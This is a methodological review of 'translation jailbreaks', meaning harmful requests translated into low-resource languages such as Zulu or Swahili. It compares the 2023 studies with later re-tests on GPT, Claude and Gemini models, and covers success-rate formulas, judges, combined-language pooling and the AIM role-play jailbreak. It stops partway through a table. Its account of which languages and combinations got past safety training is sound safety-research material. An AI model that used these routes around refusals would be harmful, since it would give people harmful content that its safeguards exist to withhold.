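# Re-tests of the 2023 low-resource-language jailbreaks on later language models

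## How a translation jailbreak is tested

A translation jailbreak is an attempt to get a harmful answer from a language model by making the request in a language other than English. The targets are chat models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers first pretrain these models on a huge amount of text, much of it from the web and in many languages, and then train them further to follow instructions. Part of this later training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is any change to a request that avoids a refusal.

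Two studies in October 2023 drew attention to translation by finding that harmful requests got through more often in low-resource languages, meaning languages with little text available for training. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4 in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. It is hard to tell from the published rates how much later models have improved, because the studies used different methods of translation, labelling and counting.

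### Mismatched generalization

Both studies took their basic ideas from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). In that paper, an attacker takes a prompt P that a safety-trained model should refuse and submits an altered prompt P′ instead. The attack works if the reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P. Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why such attacks succeed. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt makes following instructions conflict with refusing. The second, mismatched generalization, is the one relevant to translation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities in areas where it never learned to refuse.

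Their main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. When they encoded 32 harmful requests this way and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and refused the rest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, looked safer because it could not follow the encoding. It answered 3% of the requests, and 91% of its replies were unclear.

Wei and colleagues measured Base64 and listed translation as a further case. Applied to languages, the hypothesis predicts that a model is vulnerable in those it reads well enough but has not learned to refuse in. It produces nonsense in a language it cannot read, and it refuses in a language that its safety training covers. A new model with better Zulu could therefore be more or less vulnerable than its predecessor, depending on whether its safety training also covered Zulu.

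This remains a hypothesis. Yong and colleagues say their experiments show how the attack works but not why, because OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 learned these languages. Wei and colleagues note earlier claims that safety training does generalize across languages.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from the internal activations of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). For each of 31 languages, Yoo and colleagues found the direction in the activations that separates the model's ordinary assistant behaviour from role-play. The average cosine similarity to the English direction, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.58 for low-resource ones. One would expect a gap like this if training in assistant behaviour had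 carried over unevenly across languages, but the finding is a correlation, and they had no access to the training data that might explain it.

### From English request to success rate

A test begins with a set of harmful requests in English. Yong and colleagues used AdvBench, a 2023 set of 520 such requests. Deng and colleagues built their own set, MultiJail, from 15 prompts in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 300 from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour.

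Researchers then translate the requests. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate every request into twelve languages. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate theirs into nine, and other native speakers checked a random sample, with a target pass rate above 97%.

In a plain translation attack, the tester then sends the translated request to the model once, with nothing added. Deng and colleagues also tested a second condition that joined each translated request to a well-known English role-play jailbreak. Rates from that condition are much higher, but they measure the combined effect of the translation and the role-play jailbreak. Both studies set the sampling temperature to 0, so the model always picks its most probable next word and its answers vary little by chance.

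If the reply is not in English, the tester usually translates it back into English. Deng and colleagues considered the noise this adds tolerable, reasoning that a rough translation is enough to tell whether a reply is safe. Testers can also use back-translation to check the prompts before sending them. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) compared back-translated prompts with the English originals and kept only those that scored well on three similarity measures, which left 47 prompts from MultiJail.

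Finally a judge, who may be a person or another language model, sorts each reply into one of three groups. Yong and colleagues used human annotators. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4, after finding that its labels agreed closely with human ones on a first batch of prompts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The three groups are much the same in both studies:

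- A success is a reply that engages with the harmful request. For Yong and colleagues it is enough that the reply encourages the harmful aim or proposes one action that helps towards it.
- A refusal declines the request. Deng and colleagues use a wider class, "safe", which also takes in replies with no harmful content.
- An invalid response neither refuses nor helps. It may be nonsense, a misreading, or a mere translation of the request.

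A response can count as a success even if its advice is bad. Wei and colleagues, whose labels both studies adapted, did not score responses for quality or accuracy because they wanted to know whether a jailbreak could stop the model from refusing.

With S successes, R refusals or other safe replies, and I invalid responses, the attack success rate is

ASR = S / (S + R + I).

Suppose a tester sends 20 requests to an older and a newer model. All the numbers here are invented.

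| Model and language | Successes | Refusals | Invalid | ASR | Successes as share of valid replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, English | 1 | 19 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| Older model, language X | 6 | 4 | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| Newer model, language X | 8 | 11 | 1 | 40% | 42% |

The English row is the baseline, needed to tell how much of the 30% in language X is due to the language and how much to requests the model would have answered anyway. The other two rows show that the newer model is worse by the usual formula, since an attacker gets 8 answers where the older model gave 6. Yet among replies that made sense, the share of successes fell from 60% to 42%. The newer model reads language X better and also refuses more in it. The usual rate matters more to someone worried about misuse, while the share among replies that made sense better indicates whether safety training has reached the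 language. However, the older model's ten valid replies may come from requests that were unusually easy to understand.

Gaps this wide can occur in real data. In Yong and colleagues' test, two thirds of GPT-4's replies in Hmong were invalid, so dropping them would raise the Hmong rate from 29% to 86%.

Small labelling rules matter for the same reason. When a model replies that it does not understand the language, Yong and colleagues count a refusal, whereas Wei and colleagues would have called the outcome unclear. This choice doesn't affect the ASR as defined above, because the denominator includes both kinds of reply, but it can matter if someone removes invalid responses.

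Both 2023 studies also report a combined-language attack, which tries each request in several languages and counts a success if any of them works. If the older model also gives 5 successes in language Y, 2 of them on requests that already succeeded in X, the combined rate is (6 + 5 − 2) / 20, or 45%, higher than in either language alone. Adding a language can never lower the combined rate. Yong and colleagues combine four languages in each resource group and Deng and colleagues combine three, so their combined rates would not be comparable even if everything else matched.

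### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Deng and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use for pretraining. A language with more than 1% of the archive is high-resource, one between 0.1% and 1% is medium-resource, and one below 0.1% is low-resource. They took the scheme from *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023), which had a fourth tier for languages below 0.01%. They dropped that tier, so Swahili, at 0.0077%, is in the same group as Bengali, which has twelve times as much text.

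Yong and colleagues used an older scheme from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which placed languages in classes from 0 to 5 based on the number of labelled datasets in two catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages. Yong and colleagues call classes 0 to 2 low-resource, class 3 mid-resource, and classes 4 and 5 high-resource. The two schemes often classify the same language differently.

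| Language | Yong and colleagues | Share of Common Crawl in Lai and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Yoo and colleagues, November 2024 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | mid | 0.0930% | low | medium |
| Hindi | high | 0.1588% | medium | medium |
| Arabic | high | 0.6658% | medium | medium |
| Thai | mid | 0.4143% | medium | medium |
| Italian | high | 2.5712% | high | high |

Bengali is medium-resource in one 2023 study and low-resource in the other, where it fell just below the 0.1% cut-off. When Yoo and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to newer Common Crawl data, Bengali moved up to medium and Indonesian moved from medium to high, but their appendix still lists Bengali as low-resource among the nine MultiJail languages. Hindi and Arabic have stayed in the same categories. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) gives their shares of an early 2025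 crawl as 0.20% and 0.66%.

Whether a language is classed as medium-resource or low-resource can change a study's finding. Deng and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's average rate under plain translation was 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. Moving Bengali from the low-resource group to the medium-resource group changes these averages to 15.6% and 8.3%, which reverses their order. The order for GPT-4 stays the same. With only three languages in a group, comparing the same language across studies is safer than comparing group averages.

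Neither scheme measures a given model's training data. Common Crawl's language shares are estimates because software that recognizes 160 languages labels each page, explains Thom Vaughan of the Common Crawl Foundation. The foundation has also been adding non-English addresses to its crawl since October 2024, so changes in the crawl can also shift the shares. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3 was trained on more Chinese than Common Crawl would suggest, because its developer is Chinese. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) rebuilt the older classes and criticized them for depending on annotated datasets from only a few repositories. Joshi and colleagues put Afrikaans in class 3, which Yong and colleagues would call mid-resource, but Marx and Dunaiski call it low-resource because it makes up 0.0095% of Common Crawl.

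### Three kinds of re-test

The cleanest way to measure change is to repeat a 2023 protocol on a newer model, with the same translated requests, sampling settings, judge and labelling rules. Any change in the rate then comes from the model or from filters that the developer runs around it, and an outsider usually cannot tell which. A faithful repeat has to reuse the 2023 translations, because Google Translate may now translate the same requests differently. MultiJail is public, so a developer could have trained on it, and the rate might then fall on its 315 requests but hardly at all on others.

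Other researchers keep the prompts but change the judge. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail on 61 configurations of models from five families. They collected ten replies to each prompt, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. GPT-5.2 graded each reply from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (a safe refusal), with 0 for an invalid response. They counted grades 1 to 3 as unsafe and left invalid responses, only 0.7% of the total, out of the denominator as missing data. A study like this can rank its own models and languages, because one judge graded them all by one rule. It cannot by itself show that models have improved since 2023, because a difference from the 2023 rates could also come from changes in the judge, threshold or sampling. Separating these effects would require regrading the 2023 replies with the new judge or running the 2023 models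 under the new protocol.

The loosest kind of re-test keeps only the original idea and uses new prompts and languages. *TukaBench* (2026), for example, is a set of culturally grounded prompts for African languages, and native speakers label a sample of the replies. The set can reveal weaknesses that a translated English list would miss and show whether a current model is vulnerable in a language such as Hausa. It gives little evidence of change since 2023 unless someone also tests an older model on it.

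Marx and Dunaiski's study falls between these types. They machine-translated MultiJail's English requests into four African languages, tested seven newer models, and labelled the replies by hand. Most of their single-turn rates were below 10%. They infer a steep decline by comparing these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for Swahili on GPT-3.5, but that figure comes from the condition with an added role-play jailbreak. With translation alone, GPT-3.5's Swahili rate in 2023 was 7.94%, which leaves little room for a decline. DeepSeek's Swahili rate in Marx and Dunaiski's test was higher, at 13.0%.

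## What the 2023 studies measured

In the headline result of October 2023, GPT-4 answered 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages. Another team measured about 10% on the same version of GPT-4 that month. The teams chose different languages and combined their results differently, so a later study can seem to show a large drop in the attack's success rate, or no change, depending on which figure it is compared with.

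### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues ran their AdvBench test on gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, in English and twelve other languages. The table shows their results for the four languages they classify as low-resource, with English for comparison.

| Language | Success | Refusal | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
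| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |

Of the 520 requests, 5 (0.96%) succeeded in English and 276 (53.08%) in Zulu. Among the eight mid- and high-resource languages, Bengali had the highest success rate at 13.27%, followed by Thai (10.38%), Hebrew (7.12%) and Hindi (6.54%). Arabic, Mandarin, Ukrainian and Italian were all below 4%.

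Hmong and Guarani had the lowest attack success rates of the four low-resource languages, largely because about two thirds of GPT-4's replies in each were invalid. It refused only 24 of the 520 requests in Hmong. In the invalid replies, GPT-4 often just named the language of the request or translated the request into English. In others, it repeated phrases until the text meant nothing, explained a sensitive word without giving any advice, or misread the request, for example by taking a computer script for a theatre script.

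GPT-4 gave valid replies to 88% of the Scots Gaelic requests, and about half of those replies were refusals, which suggests that some of its safety training had carried over to Gaelic. The refusals include any replies in which GPT-4 claimed not to understand the language, so the share of deliberate refusals may be lower.

Many of the successful replies made sense and stayed on topic after translation back into English. Success rates were highest for requests about terrorism, financial manipulation and misinformation, according to the summary of Yong and colleagues' study that Yong wrote for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

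### How four languages make 79%

GPT-4 answered 411 of the 520 requests (79.04%) in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. The rate for each language alone was much lower, averaging about 35%.

In their abstract, Yong and colleagues give 79% as the rate at which GPT-4 engages with the translated requests, but do not mention that reaching this rate takes four languages. The first author's summary opens with "nearly 80%" for languages such as Zulu and explains the combination only further down. The technology news site The Decoder reported 79% for rare languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, which overstates the Zulu rate by half and the Gaelic rate by more than 80%.

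A high combined rate is what one would expect from the four separate rates. Suppose that success in one language were independent of success in another. The chance that a request fails in all four would then be the product of the four failure rates, and the combined rate would be

1 − (0.4692 × 0.5692 × 0.7115 × 0.8404) ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

The real figure is five points lower because the successes overlap. GPT-4 answered 109 requests in none of the four languages, compared with an expected 83 if the successes were independent. Presumably some requests are hard to get through in any language. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula 1 − (1 − p)^K for the chance that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds, where p is the chance that each one does. By that formula, an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of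 succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

The formula also gives a fairer English baseline. Yong and colleagues compare the 79% rate, which combines four attempts, with a rate below 1% for a single attempt in English. Four independent attempts at the English rate would succeed about 3.8% of the time, which is still far below 79%. The combined rate is a sensible measure of the danger from someone willing to try several languages, but a poor measure of how GPT-4 behaves in any one of them. The combined rates for the mid-resource group (21.92%) and the high-resource group (10.96%) also pool four languages each, so they can fairly be compared with 79.04%.

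Yong and colleagues also compared translation with several other jailbreaks, which they tried in English. The most successful was AIM, a popular role-play prompt that tells the model to act as an amoral chatbot, and it worked on 55.77% of the requests. A prompt that forbids the usual phrases of refusal worked on 11.92%, and Base64 encoding on 0.19%. They suggest that OpenAI may already have added defences against Base64. They conclude that translation matches or surpasses the best known attacks. Zulu alone roughly matches AIM, but translation surpasses AIM only when all four languages are pooled, which gives it four attempts per request to AIM's one. They also noticed that the replies to AIM were more detailed than those in low-resource languages, probably because GPT-4 writes better in English.

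### MultiJail with and without a jailbreak prompt

Deng and colleagues also tested gpt-4-0613, along with gpt-3.5-turbo-0613. They began with a pilot on GPT-3.5, using 15 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report machine-translated into 30 languages. The average success rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. These prompts were unusually hard to defend against because they had been written to get past safety mechanisms.

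The main test used the full MultiJail set, with human translations into nine languages. GPT-3.5's low-resource average was 14.92%, about a quarter of the figure from the pilot, which used the same version of the model.

Deng and colleagues called the translation-only condition "unintentional" because a speaker of Bengali or Swahili might run into harmful content by accident. They called the condition that added a role-play jailbreak, AIM, "intentional". These names are confusing because Yong and colleagues treat sending a translated request alone as a deliberate attack, and a reader looking for the results of that attack may turn to the "intentional" condition by mistake.

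| Language | GPT-3.5, translation only | GPT-4, translation only | GPT-3.5, with AIM | GPT-4, with AIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| High-resource average | 4.34% | 3.60% | 81.90% | 40.21% |
| Medium-resource average | 11.32% | 4.13% | 81.48% | 37.14% |
| Low-resource average | 14.92% | 10.16% | 79.37% | 44.76% |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% | 83.17% | 38.41% |
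| Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% | 83.49% | 43.49% |
| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | 71.43% | 52.38% |
| Average of all nine non-English languages | 10.19% | 5.96% | 80.92% | 40.71% |

With translation only, Deng and colleagues conclude that harmful replies are about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The averages support this for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the GPT-3.5 ratio depends heavily on Bengali. Without Bengali, its low-resource average is a little under twice its high-resource one. GPT-4 was safer overall but did slightly worse in Javanese, with 36 harmful replies out of 315 against 27 for GPT-3.5. That difference is too small to support a conclusion, though it fits the idea that a more capable model can be more vulnerable in a language it has only recently become able to process.

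Adding AIM raises GPT-3.5's Swahili rate from 7.94% to 83.49%. But AIM with the original English prompts already succeeded 72.06% of the time, so translation into Swahili adds only about 11 points. With AIM, GPT-3.5's results also no longer follow the order of the resource groups, and its average is slightly lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak prompt dominates the model's behaviour, so the language matters little. When they translated AIM itself into each language, GPT-3.5's average fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They attribute this to GPT-3.5 no longer fully understanding the instructions.

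Deng and colleagues also calculated how often a prompt worked in at least one of the nine languages. With translation only, the rate was 44.76% on GPT-3.5 and 27.30% on GPT-4. If success in each language were independent, the rates would have been about 63% and 43%. This shortfall is much wider than in Yong and colleagues' test, which means that the same prompts tended to get through in several languages and each extra language added less than expected. With the AIM jailbreak prompt added, the combined rates were 99.37% and 79.05%. The GPT-4 rate is almost identical to Yong and colleagues' 79.04%, but this is a coincidence, since their figure pools only four languages and includes no jailbreak prompt.

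Random sampling does not seem to have mattered much. Deng and colleagues repeated the translation-only test on GPT-3.5 three times with some randomness in word choice, and the average rose from 10.19% to 11.44%. In Bengali it rose from 28.25% to 31.85%, and the ranking of the resource groups stayed the same. The team also tested three open-weight models, including Llama 2 and Vicuna.

Deng and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 generate 50 English training examples, of which 30% were harmful requests with an explanation of why they were inappropriate, and translate them into the nine test languages. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on the resulting 500 examples cut its average rate from 10.19% to 3.95% with translation only, and from 80.92% to 60.00% with AIM. Later developers could evidently remove much of the plain translation problem with a small amount of safety training in the right languages, at least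 in languages the model already handled. However, in a separate comparison, average accuracy on two general language tests fell from 46.67% with no safety examples in the training data to 41.39% when they made up 30% of it. Deng and colleagues suspect that the training replies were too simple, since most just rejected the request and briefly gave a reason.

### Why the results for GPT-4 differ

Yong and colleagues report a rate of 79.04% and Deng and colleagues 10.16% for gpt-4-0613 in low-resource languages, both at temperature 0 and without a jailbreak prompt. The largest part of the gap comes from aggregation, because Yong and colleagues' figure is a combined rate and Deng and colleagues' is an average. Yong and colleagues' average is 35%, compared with 10% for Deng and colleagues. The combined rates are 79.04% over four languages for Yong and colleagues and 22.86% over three for Deng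 and colleagues.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the choice of languages, since the two low-resource groups have none in common. The gap is especially large between Swahili and Zulu, where the attack success rates against GPT-4 were 6.35% and 53.08%. The two languages are related, and both fall far below the 0.1% cut-off, though Marx and Dunaiski put Swahili at 0.0095% of Common Crawl and Zulu at 0.0011%. Without a shared language to compare, it is unclear whether the two tests were equally hard, so the gap doesn't establish that safety training had reached Swahili but not Zulu.

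There are five non-English languages that both teams tested, although they class some of them differently. Here the results for GPT-4 are fairly close.

| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |

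Excluding English, the averages are 6.1% and 5.5%. The two teams used different prompts, translators and judges for these languages, so together those differences can't have had much effect on the average, though they may have partly cancelled out. The Thai rates differ by a factor of two. The Italian rates differ by more, but they are based on 3 successes in one study and 8 in the other.

Both teams ran AIM on gpt-4-0613 in English, but Yong and colleagues measured 55.77% and Deng and colleagues 28.25%. Neither language nor translation can explain the gap, so the main remaining explanations are the prompts and the judge.

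AdvBench consists of blunt commands to produce something harmful, while most MultiJail prompts are opening messages from people trying to provoke an early Anthropic model. The judges also followed different rules. Yong and colleagues' annotators counted a reply as a success if it encouraged the harmful aim, even without useful advice. Deng and colleagues told their GPT-4 judge to assess only the content of the reply and disregard any harm in the request. A reply in the voice of AIM's amoral character will often be encouraging whatever else it contains, so the looser rule could well have raised the success rate. Measuring that effect would require labelling both sets of replies by one rule.

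The translation method seems to matter less. When Deng and colleagues replaced their human translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's average rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. However, machine translation may be much worse for Hmong or Guarani than for the nine languages they tested.

### XSafety

A third set of results from October 2023 gives another baseline for GPT-3.5. In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced XSafety, a set of 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages. They translated the prompts with Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct them over two rounds. The model gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, which Deng and colleagues also used, gave unsafe replies 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages. The rate was highest in Bengali, at 37.4%.

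XSafety selected languages that the models could hold a conversation in, and its results support the general finding that English is safer. They fit less well with the idea that models are safer in languages with more resources. Japanese makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, yet GPT-3.5's unsafe rate was higher in Japanese (21.0%) than in Hindi (18.3%) or Arabic (9.2%).

The rates are hard to compare with the others because XSafety covers much more than harmful requests. Its 14 categories include insults, questions about mental health, and attempts to make a model ignore the user's original question. The category with the highest unsafe rates on GPT-3.5 was a multiple-choice test of common sense about physical dangers, which a model can fail through ignorance even if it is still willing to refuse harmful requests. For the other categories, Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge each reply,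 translated into English, as safe or unsafe, with no option to mark it invalid.

When checked against people, this judge was right in 88.5% of 1,400 cases. In a larger check of GPT-3.5's replies, it was somewhat too severe outside English. It rated 13.6% of Hindi replies unsafe, compared with 9.3% for the annotators, while the two rates were nearly equal in English. Some of the gap between English and other languages may therefore come from the judge's errors, though the annotators also found English the safest.

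Wang and colleagues also found that a short instruction to think in English before replying reduced GPT-3.5's unsafe rate from 16.8% to 9.7%, averaged over four languages and three categories. This is some evidence for mismatched generalization, since the instruction contained no new information about safety. It seems to have led the model to apply its English training to requests in other languages.

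### Baselines for a later study

For a repeat of the plain translation attack with MultiJail, the right baseline is Deng and colleagues' translation-only rate for the same language. The only 2023 rate for Zulu here is Yong and colleagues' 53.08%, which is for GPT-4 on AdvBench, so a Zulu test with MultiJail prompts has no matched baseline. The table lists the main baselines. Non-English rows are for translation alone unless they mention AIM, and English rows involve no translation.

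| Study | Condition | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | English | not tested | 0.96% |
| Yong and colleagues | Zulu | not tested | 53.08% |
| Yong and colleagues | Four low-resource languages, average | not tested | 35.24% |
| Yong and colleagues | Four low-resource languages, combined | not tested | 79.04% |
| Deng and colleagues | English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Deng and colleagues | Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% |
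| Deng and colleagues | Three low-resource languages, average | 14.92% | 10.16% |
| Deng and colleagues | Three low-resource languages, combined | 35.24% | 22.86% |
| Deng and colleagues | Nine languages, combined | 44.76% | 27.30% |
| Deng and colleagues | Swahili with AIM | 83.49% | 43.49% |
| Deng and colleagues | Nine languages with AIM, average | 80.92% | 40.71% |
| Deng and colleagues | Nine languages with AIM, combined | 99.37% | 79.05% |
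| Wang and colleagues | English | 1.0% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Bengali | 37.4% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Nine languages, average | 15.9% | not tested |

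## Plain translation on later GPT, Claude and Gemini models

In most outside tests of newer closed models, plain translation gets few harmful answers. There are exceptions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered more than half of one set of harmful requests in Yoruba. The low rates in the other tests mostly can't be read as a fall since 2023, because most of the tests use prompts or languages that nobody tried then.

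### Marx and Dunaiski's single-turn test

Marx and Dunaiski published their study in May 2026, but the seven models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok 3 mini.

The four languages were Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, and the translations came from Google Translate. To pass the back-translation filter, a prompt had to score more than one standard deviation above the average for its language on all three similarity measures. The 47 prompts that passed are about 15% of MultiJail. The researchers sent each prompt in a new conversation and sorted the replies by hand into harmful, safe and invalid. They used the developers' default settings, whereas the 2023 studies had used a temperature of 0.

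Only DeepSeek's rate of harmful replies exceeded 10% in any language, reaching 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. The other six models stayed at or below 10%, which is at most four harmful replies to the 47 prompts in each language. Every model had its lowest rate in English.

Marx and Dunaiski used chi-squared tests to check whether language affected the models' replies. These tests give the probability, p, of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if language had no effect. Language clearly affected the mix of harmful, safe and invalid replies (p < 0.001). When they merged the safe and invalid replies and compared them with the harmful ones, p was 0.089, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also found no significant effect for any single model, and concluded that language does not determine whether a reply is harmful.

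This conclusion is too strong. With so few harmful replies per model and language, only a very large effect could have reached significance for a single model. The test on all the models together has more data, but it doesn't account for English being lowest on all seven. That would be unlikely if language had no effect, although the models received the same prompts and so are not seven independent tests.

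### The comparison with 83.49%

Marx and Dunaiski also conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards of current models, though the multi-turn conversations in their separate experiment often did. As evidence of a change, they cite the 83.49% rate for Swahili on GPT-3.5, but that attack combined translation with the AIM jailbreak. Deng and colleagues measured rates of 7.94% on GPT-3.5 and 6.35% on GPT-4 for translation alone.

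A model with a rate of 83.49% would give about 39 harmful replies to 47 prompts, while a model with the translation-only rates would give three or four. The six models other than DeepSeek gave at most four, so a model as vulnerable as GPT-4 was in 2023 would usually have produced a similar result. It would have had about a 5% chance of giving no harmful replies. A test of this size can't show even that the rate has halved.

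The translation-only rates are also an imperfect baseline. Deng and colleagues used human translations of all 315 prompts and a GPT-4 judge. The 47 prompts kept after filtering are unlikely to be typical of the 315, since prompts that survive a round trip through Google Translate are probably shorter and simpler than average.

The finding that holds up is that plain translation into Swahili rarely worked on these six models, just as it rarely worked on this benchmark in 2023. To find out whether the 83.49% rate still holds, someone would have to attach AIM to the Swahili prompts again and test them on newer models. Even then, a low rate might only mean that developers had trained their models to refuse AIM.

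The Zulu result is a better sign of progress than the Swahili one. Yong and colleagues measured a 53.08% success rate for Zulu on GPT-4, which would be about 25 harmful replies to 47 prompts. GPT-4o gave at most four. The size of the fall is uncertain because the two tests used different prompts, and Yong and colleagues counted a reply as a success even if it only encouraged the harmful aim. But the two 2023 teams' methods gave similar average rates for GPT-4 in the non-English languages they both tested, so the prompts and the judge probably don't explain the whole difference in Zulu. Some of the difference could come from invalid replies, which also lower the rate.

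### MultiJail on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro

The closest thing to a repeat of the 2023 MultiJail test on recent closed models is a side experiment in a study of Korean. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, ran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. They report the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages and leave out the rates themselves. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. (Their text puts the gaps within 1%, which conflicts with the Gemini figure, so that one is less certain.)

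In 2023 the same gap was 6.6 points for GPT-4 and 10.6 for GPT-3.5. The newer result is the best evidence in this section that low-resource languages have lost most of their advantage for an attacker, because the prompts are the same and the comparison is within each model. It does not show how safe the models are, since a gap of 0.2 points could mean about 1% unsafe responses in both language groups or about 20% in both. Developers may also have trained on MultiJail.

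The main part of the study gives some further evidence from Korean, which Deng and colleagues class as medium-resource. Lee and colleagues collected 1,235 harmful prompts about national security and public safety, and had native speakers translate them. The prompts contained role-play and other jailbreak tricks. In one experiment they removed the tricks and left direct requests of one or two sentences, so its Korean version is a plain translation attack.

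They scored replies with a panel of three language models, which answered up to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contained particular kinds of harmful content. Each question had a weight from 1 to 3 according to severity. If w is the weight of a question and y is 1 when the panel answers yes and 0 when it answers no, the score of a reply is

risk = Σ(w × y) / Σw,

with 0 for a refusal. By this measure, closed models gave slightly less harmful content when the direct requests were in Korean than when they were in English. In 2023 the effect went the other way. Plain translation into Korean raised GPT-4's success rate from 0.95% to 3.81%, and GPT-3.5's from 0.63% to 9.84%. The scores aren't comparable with the 2023 rates, but it is notable that the direction has changed. Lee and colleagues suggest that recent models may treat Korean as a sign of risk and become more cautious.

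Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception here too. With the jailbreak tricks left in, it was one of two models out of 14 that showed little or no reduction in Korean in most subject areas.

### Welsh and Tamil in April 2025

An earlier test gave the opposite impression of Google's models. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model that refuses a request also refuses other versions with the same meaning. They used language models to write 500 harmful requests and machine-translated them into Welsh and Tamil, which make up 0.012% and 0.047% of Common Crawl.

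They graded replies with StrongREJECT, a published method in which a version of GPT-4 scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much it helps with the harmful request. They ran each request three times and counted it as a success if any run scored above 0. Their results for text requests are below.

| Model | English | Welsh | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 18% | 28% |
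| Claude 3 Haiku | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Broomfield and colleagues say that most of the models did worse in translation than in English. This is clear for GPT-4o mini in both Welsh and Tamil, for GPT-4o in Welsh and for Claude 3 Haiku in Tamil. GPT-4o did about as well in Tamil as in English, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had very low rates throughout.

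Only the two Gemini models resisted every translated text request, but a score of 0 can mean either that the model refused or that it failed to understand. Broomfield and colleagues found that, across the models, only 44.82% of the Welsh and Tamil text requests were properly understood, so safety training may not fully explain this result. The samples also seem to have been small. The Welsh and Tamil rates are all multiples of 2%, and their standard errors are consistent with about 50 requests per language, compared with 500 in English. If a model gives no harmful answers to 50 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 6%.

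These results cannot be compared directly with those from 2023, because neither main study that year reported rates for Welsh or Tamil. GPT-4o's English rate of 10% is also about ten times the rate both 2023 studies found for GPT-4. Either the requests were harder to refuse or the scoring was more sensitive, and taking the worst of three runs must have raised the rate too.

The same paper contains some much higher figures, such as 84% for Claude 3 Sonnet with Welsh. They come from a separate experiment that combined two attacks, like AIM with Swahili. The prompts asked for the answer in Welsh and added a sentence indicating how a harmful answer might begin.

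### African languages on newer models

*TukaBench* tested more recent models, and its results vary most within the Claude family. One part of the benchmark, a plain translation attack, uses the 100 harmful prompts of JailbreakBench, a widely used English set, translated into seven African languages. Two translators per language corrected machine translations and kept the original Western setting. The models ran without random sampling, as in 2023, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply substantively fulfilled the harmful request.

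| Model | English | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo | Chichewa | Swahili | Xhosa | Yoruba | African average |
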